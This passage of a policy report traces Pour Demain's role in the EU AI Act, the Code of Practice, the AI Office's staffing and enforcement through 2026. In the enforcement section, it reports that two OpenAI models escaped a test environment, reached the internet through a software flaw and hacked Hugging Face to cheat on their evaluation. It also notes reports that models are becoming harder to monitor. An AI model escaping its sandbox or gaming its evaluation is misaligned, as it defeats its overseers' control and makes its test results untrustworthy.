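| Make the use of AI transparent, with public registers for the administration | Swiss list | Notice to people affected by many high-risk systems; registration by public bodies, with a non-public section for police and migration | Partly met |
| Make clear who is liable, for instance by reversing the burden of proof | Swiss list | No general rules on compensation or the burden of proof | Not met |
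| Allow associations to sue | Swiss list | Collective actions for consumers | Partly met |
| Create oversight bodies that take complaints and investigate | Swiss list | Complaints to national market surveillance authorities, which can investigate | Met |

The second row depends on what one takes the consensus to have been. For all but the most capable models, the final rules are clearly weaker than Parliament's draft, but they are fairly close to the tiered plan the presidency proposed in autumn. That plan is probably the fairer comparison for Marti and Mayencourt, because it was the text under negotiation when they were writing in late November, and by that measure they got most of what they wanted.

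The third row is also open to interpretation, since the paper's point may only have been that strict rules and innovation can coexist.

### Pour Demain and the outcome

Pour Demain got the binding rules it most wanted, as did everyone else who had defended them. This is weak evidence of its influence, because such rules were likely even without its campaign. Parliament had supported duties on model developers since May, and no Act could pass without its consent. The Commission and the Spanish presidency were also working on tiered duties.

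Counting the matches between an organisation's requests and the final Act can mislead, as Google's record shows. In October, Google asked the Commission to establish a code of practice for the most advanced models and argued that computing power was an unsuitable measure of risk. The Act contains both a code of practice and a computing threshold. By that measure, Google influenced the code but had no influence on the threshold, although France, Germany and Italy had also pressed for codes and had far more say in the Council.

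The timing makes a large effect on the text even less likely. If Hacker was right about the basis of the compromise, Spain had proposed that basis a day before the article appeared, so the article could not have inspired it. The article could still have strengthened somebody's resolve in the following week.

Other groups have made stronger claims. The campaign group ControlAI says in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* that it "defeated" the exemption for foundation models. It dates its campaign to November and December 2023, when Parliament had already opposed such an exemption for months, and it names no negotiator or government whose position it changed. Its claim to have drawn media and public attention to the issue is more modest and easier to believe.

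KIRA is more careful in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, where it describes its efforts without claiming credit for the result. It reports that it argued for binding transparency and evaluation duties on providers of general-purpose AI, that the December draft contained such duties, and that it then urged the German government to approve the draft in the Council. Pour Demain, KIRA and ControlAI all wanted developers of foundation models to have duties under the Act, so it is impossible to tell from the final text which of them, if any, made a difference.

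Other explanations for the rules on models do not involve think tanks. CERRE attributes the rules to the arrival of large models such as ChatGPT while lawmakers were still working on the Act. This fits the drafts reasonably well, since the Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rules and Parliament added detailed ones within seven months of ChatGPT's release. It cannot be a complete explanation, because the French presidency of the Council had proposed a definition of general-purpose AI six months before that release. Haziyev points to the dispute between France and Germany, which helps explain the compromise but not Parliament's original demand. Haziyev relied on legislative texts, national strategies and public statements, which would probably not reveal a private conversation between a think tank and an official.

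Better evidence of Pour Demain's influence would be a meeting with a negotiator, an amendment that used its wording, or an official who credited it with changing a decision. Some of this can be checked because Parliament already required its lead negotiators in 2023 to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. It is unconfirmed whether any of these records connect Pour Demain with the Act.

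If the article had an effect, it was most likely in Germany. It criticised the German government directly in a German briefing for policy professionals, and the government remained undecided for another two months. During that time, a little pressure could have mattered more there than in Brussels, where the main positions were already firm. But the coalition parties were divided, the Chancellery had to step in, and KIRA and others were pressing for the same decision, so Pour Demain's influence on it was probably very small.

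## The code of practice, the AI Office and enforcement, 2024 to 2026

Once the Act was law, Pour Demain turned to how the EU would apply it. Jimmy Farrell did most of its public work on this. He had followed the Act from inside Parliament's internal market committee and, according to Tech Policy Press, had worked with industry as a public affairs consultant. The Act had left open how thoroughly developers must test their models, and nobody knew whether the Commission would have enough experts to check the results.

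### Farrell's guide to the Code of Practice

Farrell published a guide to the Code of Practice in July 2024 and revised it as the drafting went on. He wrote the 30 October 2024 edition with Afek Shamir, a fellow at Pour Demain, and the August 2025 update with Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute.

Farrell and Shamir explain in *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* (2024) that the EU needed a code because standards take too long to write. The European standards bodies often need three years to produce one, and the Commission had not yet drafted its request for standards on general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, so without a code, companies would have had obligations but no agreed way to meet them for at least two years. Farrell and Shamir expected the later standards to be based on the Code. They warned that developers who stayed outside it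 might find compliance harder to prove, and pointed to X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's code on disinformation.

The guide is mostly explanation. The closest it comes to a request is Farrell and Shamir's statement that the Code's contents are meant to reflect the Act's intentions faithfully, including on health, safety and fundamental rights. There is no public evidence of what else Pour Demain sought in the Code, or that it commented on a draft. In a caption, Farrell and Shamir write that the published drafting timeline was out of date and that confidentiality prevented them from sharing a new one. They had evidently seen or heard of papers meant for participants, which suggests that Pour Demain may have been a participant.

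### Drafting the Code

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and the AI Office received almost 430 submissions in a separate consultation. Participants joined working groups on transparency and copyright, on assessing systemic risks, on reducing those risks, and on developers' internal governance. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups without pay and used the comments to write three drafts and a final text. One of them, Daniel Privitera, was a vice-chair of the group on reducing risks, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Privitera was the head of KIRA and had argued for strict rules in Table.Media in 2023. KIRA therefore had a documented role in writing the Code, while Pour Demain did not.

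Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission justified these on the grounds that developers would be the ones applying the Code, and promised to share the minutes. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called this privileged access, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a study by Torchio and Goodger (2025) for the European Policy Centre in Brussels. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions but do not say which points came from them.

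Much of the argument was about which risks a developer had to assess. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second separated compulsory risks, including nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", such as risks to infrastructure and fundamental rights. Critics objected that this made it optional to assess large-scale discrimination. The third draft kept the division and weakened the wording further. In March 2025 Benifei and Artigas, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and the Spanish presidency respectively, wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen with other members of Parliament (Benifei and Artigas, 2025). They asked for a strong Code and urged her to reject a weak one. American officials also tried to influence the text.

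The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it has to:

1. write a framework that explains how it will assess systemic risks and what level of risk it will accept;
2. examine each model for four named dangers (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) and look for others, such as harm to mental health;
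3. test the model and bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies;
4. reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable;
5. give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release;
6. report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The Act had omitted outside evaluators, but the Code brought them back for companies that sign, a notable gain for supporters of strict rules. However, the drafters removed protections for whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodger also criticise the timing of the report, because regulators may learn of a dangerous ability only once the model is on sale. They want developers to share interim reports earlier.

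The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also include Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the companies whose interests had worried the German and French governments in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Farrell and Shamir had guessed in 2024 that something like it might follow.

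### Staffing the AI Office

Safety reports are of little use unless the AI Office has staff who can judge them. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, wrote that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the Act in December 2023. He complained that the new posts also covered other work, such as international coordination, and wanted more than 200 people by the end of 2025 in the two units that deal with compliance and safety. The European Commission (2024) confirmed the figure of 80 and said that the new experts would more than double the staff working on AI.

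Later figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*; Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, which reports a reply by Virkkunen; and Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

| Date | Whole office | Staff on the Act or on model safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 implementing the Act | Voss |
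| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | 27 technology specialists recruited in 2024 | Transformer |
| Spring 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | Not given | 36 in the unit that evaluates models | Stan |

The difference between 36 and "more than 40" may only reflect vacancies or a different way of counting. The office grew roughly as the Commission had planned, but its safety unit remained small. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more posts, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision.

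Money is one reason for the slow growth. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn over $1 million. The Commission also hires only EU citizens, and its procedures take months, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Transformer put the office's budget at €46.5 million. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started with £100 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

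Virkkunen gave the spring 2026 figures to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency was helping and that companies would have to grant access to their models from August. She gave the size of the team but not the number of models it can test.

The British institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, and no law to enforce. The AI Office's specialists have to both test models and enforce the law. The European Commission (2026) listed building and running tests, investigating infringements and monitoring the market among their possible tasks in a July 2026 call for applicants. About 40 people can probably read companies' reports, ask informed questions and supervise outside testers, but they can hardly repeat the main tests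 in four areas of risk on every new model from every large developer several times a year.

Farrell made Pour Demain's only dated request about the AI Office's resources in April 2026. Torchio and Goodger had called for more technical staff in September 2025, but that was their own recommendation.

### Farrell on Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced about two weeks earlier, prompted the request. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) describes it as a large step in automating cyberattacks. The model had found thousands of weaknesses in software the internet depends on, and it was the first to complete all 32 steps of the British institute's simulated attack on a company network without human help. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected American companies access so they could repair their systems.

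The British institute published its own tests within six days, and two days later the government wrote to business leaders about the danger. Farrell admired the speed but pointed out that Britain still depended on the company's goodwill. The EU had legal powers that Britain lacked, but fewer experts, and those experts were several levels away from political leaders. Farrell wanted the EU to combine the strengths of both:

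- The Commission should look for ways to pay technical experts more. Britain had offered double the normal civil service salary by booking the cost as research and development.
- Technology specialists should move towards permanent contracts. Theirs came up for renewal every year and ended after six years at most.
- The AI Office's experts should have a direct line to the offices of Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen when a model's abilities jump. Von der Leyen and national leaders should ideally have their own AI advisers.
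- Outside experts should be able to warn decision-makers quickly, through channels like those under the EU's law on online platforms.
- A future revision of the Act should require authorisation before a model with systemic risk goes on the market.

The proposals on pay and contracts address problems that Transformer had documented, though the EU's rigid pay scales may rule out the British solution. Farrell also noted that the office still had no lead scientific adviser, though applications for the post had closed in December 2024.

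Authorisation before release is a much larger demand. It extends the comparison with medicines that Marti and Mayencourt made in 2023, when nobody in the negotiations was proposing to license models. Farrell named medicines, aircraft, chemicals and medical devices as products for which EU law does not usually let companies alone decide on release. Even an AI system for hiring needs a conformity assessment before sale, but the most capable models do not.

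The case was stronger than in 2023 because a developer had judged its own model too dangerous for general release, and a public body had tested the danger directly. Farrell added that OpenAI had just announced a similarly capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with far looser restrictions, so the public's protection depended on which company had built the model.

An authority that approves models needs a standard for passing them and enough staff to avoid long delays. Farrell does not say what the standard would be, and a safety unit of about 40 people would cause such delays. Requiring approval before sale would also do little about a model that is stolen, or that escapes from a test, before its developer applies for approval.

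Meanwhile, Anthropic voluntarily briefed the Commission on the model's technical details and cyber risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, and was in regular contact with the AI Office as a signatory of the Code.

### The 2026 amendments and meetings in Parliament

That spring the EU was also negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to simplify the Act. One round of talks collapsed because the centre-right in Parliament, with German support, wanted machinery and medical devices to fall under their own sectoral laws instead of the AI Act. The EU later postponed important rules for high-risk systems, including the duty of some users to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, which now applies from 2 December 2027. It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

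No public evidence shows that Pour Demain took a position on these amendments. Farrell's article appeared during the talks but does not discuss them. He wanted stricter rules on models, but the delay concerned other parts of the Act, so he could have supported or opposed it.

Pour Demain also has little recorded contact with members of Parliament. MP of the Week's *Axel VOSS* (2026), a website's copy of Parliament's records, includes "Pour Demain Europe" in an entry for 1 September 2025 on copyright and generative AI. The same entry lists more than 100 other organisations, including Google, Netflix and the Premier League, so the meeting was not private. Other meetings are unconfirmed and would be easy to miss, because members have logged 63,518 meetings since mid-2024 and do not always use an organisation's registered name, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the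 EU's ear?* (2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models had used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on their own evaluation.

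OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act, though it was unclear whether the Act applied. The *New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, called this a murky area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Farrell had argued in April that the rules apply as early as pre-training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. He relied on a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, that refers to risks over a model's whole lifecycle. Article 55 gives his argument firmer support because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Article 55 is hard to reconcile with the testing exemption, and a court may eventually have to decide between them.

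The Commission used its powers for the first time in late August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had sent formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models, without naming them. As Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported, the Commission asked:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
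- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine. It can also order a company to take specific measures.

Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the Commission's position that the law is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans.

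*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Pour Demain issued that month's open letter calling for full enforcement with The Future Society and CeSIA, two other organisations that work on AI policy. The letter was addressed to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with every step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

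They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report, such as the computing power they used and their evaluation results. This is a sensible priority because the strictest duties usually depend on a developer's own count of its training computation, which outsiders cannot easily verify. The organisations urged the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed, and argued that all these measures would benefit European companies.
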